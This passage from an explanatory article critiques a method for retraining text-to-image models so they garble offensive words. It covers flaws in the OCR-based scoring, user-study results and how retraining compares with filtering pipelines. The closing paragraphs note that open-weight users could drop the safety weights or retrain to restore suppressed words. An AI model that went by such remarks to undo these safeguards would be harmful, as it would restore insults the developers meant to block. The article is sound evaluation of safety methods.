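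Kumar and colleagues also tested two variations of their method. Training every attention layer in SD3 took more than twice as long and changed offensive words by only 0.49 edits, compared with 1.10 for harmless ones. Training the CLIP text encoders instead of the image model changed offensive words by 2.05 edits and harmless ones by 0.75. The team considers this worse than the main method because the gap between offensive and harmless words is smaller. But it damaged harmless text less than the main method did, and whether two extra edits are enough depends on whether people can still read the insult.

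### Grading the repair with the same OCR

The numbers in the table come from the adapted edit distance described at the start, the N-gram Levenshtein distance. For a requested word *w* of *n* pieces and an OCR output *z*, it is

*D*(*w*, *z*) = min *d*(*w*, *g*),

where *d* is the ordinary edit distance and *g* runs through every sequence of one to *n* + 1 consecutive pieces in *z*.

The measure is circular, however, because it relies on EasyOCR, and the project began because people can read some words that EasyOCR can't. If the retrained model bends every letter of "idiot" so that EasyOCR returns five wrong characters, the distance is 5 and the treatment looks like a success, even if people can still read the insult. The toxicity scores in Staniszewski and colleagues' test have the same problem. They chose EasyOCR because models that process the whole image tend to guess text from context.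 That makes sense for checking spelling, but people also guess from context, so they may read insults that EasyOCR misses.

The distance also gives a low score to the best possible outcome. If the model drew "idiom" exactly as in training, the distance from "idiot" would be 1, which counts as almost no effect. GPT-4 was instructed to pick partners with similar spelling, so a model that replaced every insult with its partner would probably score low. SD3's average of 5.47 after training suggests that it mostly garbles the offensive words instead of writing their partners.

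Word length probably distorts the comparison as well. The harmless test words were short, such as "cub" and "hill", and split into 1.1 pieces on average, while the offensive ones split into 2.7. If a treatment ruined half the letters in every word, an eight-letter insult would change by four edits and a four-letter harmless word by two. The method would then seem selective even though it damaged both words in the same proportion.

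The user study partly answers these objections, because people judged the pictures instead of software.

| Prompt | Volunteers' judgment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive word | Unsafe | 78.67% | 26.56% |
| Misspelled offensive word | Unsafe | 76.41% | 11.45% |
| Harmless word | Readable | 83.43% | 55.40% |

The training removed about two thirds of the offensive images that people recognised, and 85% of the misspelled ones. It also made a third of the readable harmless text unreadable, so although the effect is selective, the generator would be hard to sell.

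Kumar and colleagues interpret the result for misspelled words, which weren't in the training data, as a sign that the model learned to suppress disguised insults. But the model may have become worse at writing any unfamiliar string, and readers find a damaged misspelling harder to recognize than a damaged dictionary word. A test with misspelled harmless words or unusual surnames would help distinguish these explanations. If the surnames came out just as badly, the method would be harming the users who most need the generator to copy their text faithfully.

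It is also unclear which trained model the volunteers saw. The earlier version of the paper reports much larger changes for SD3 (4.80 edits for harmless words and 6.90 for offensive ones), but the user study's figures are the same in both versions.

### Keeping the pipeline as one layer

For a company that runs its own generator, the ordinary pipeline compares fairly well with retraining. It caught 76% of the offensive images from SD3, and some of the 24% it missed were illegible. After retraining, volunteers still judged 27% of images unsafe. The two figures come from different sets of images, possibly from different generators, but they give no reason to abandon the pipeline. It costs little to run and catches most insults that the generator spells correctly. It is also easy to audit, because an operator can store the extracted string, the score and the threshold for every blocked image.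 If a customer complains about a blocked poster, the operator can see, for example, that OCR read "idiom" as "idiot" and fix that case, whereas a retrained generator leaves no such record when it garbles a harmless word.

The pipeline can also reduce the computing time a VLM needs by selecting which images it reviews. In the earlier example of a million images, the pipeline with the lower threshold flags 970 of the 1,000 offensive images and 19,980 harmless ones. Suppose a VLM then reviews only those 20,950 images, confirming 95% of the offensive ones and clearing 90% of the harmless ones. These accuracy figures are invented. The system would block about 920 offensive images and 2,000 harmless ones, compared with 910 and 9,990 at the original threshold without a VLM. At ShieldGemma-2's speed, the reviews would take one graphics card less than 7 hours, compared with 13 days for the full million.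 The VLM would not review the 30 offensive images that the pipeline misses. To catch those, the operator would have to send it other images too, such as any with a string that isn't in a dictionary.

Adding retraining to the pipeline may help less than the separate figures suggest. If the pipeline still caught 76% of offensive images after retraining, only about 6% of requests would result in an unsafe image getting through. But retraining works by damaging letters, which the pipeline handles worst. In the extreme case, it would miss all of the remaining 27%. Nobody has published a test of the two together, although ToxicBench has everything needed to run one.

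The strongest case for changing the model itself is that users of open-weight models can leave out an external filter. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* concludes that producing harmful images at scale takes only an open language model and a consumer graphics card. A change to the weights stays in place when someone downloads the model, if the developer has merged the LoRA tables into the original ones. If the developer publishes them as a separate file, users can leave them out as easily as a filter.

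Users can retrain the model whether or not the change has been merged into it. Staniszewski and colleagues improved SDXL's spelling by training only its three text-writing layers on about 74,000 captioned images, and similar training could plausibly restore words that a developer had suppressed. Kumar and colleagues don't report testing this. People who want the words can also keep using the older versions of SD3 and SDXL already on their computers. But most users of an open model will never retrain it, so the change could still prevent many accidental insults in apps that small companies build on it.
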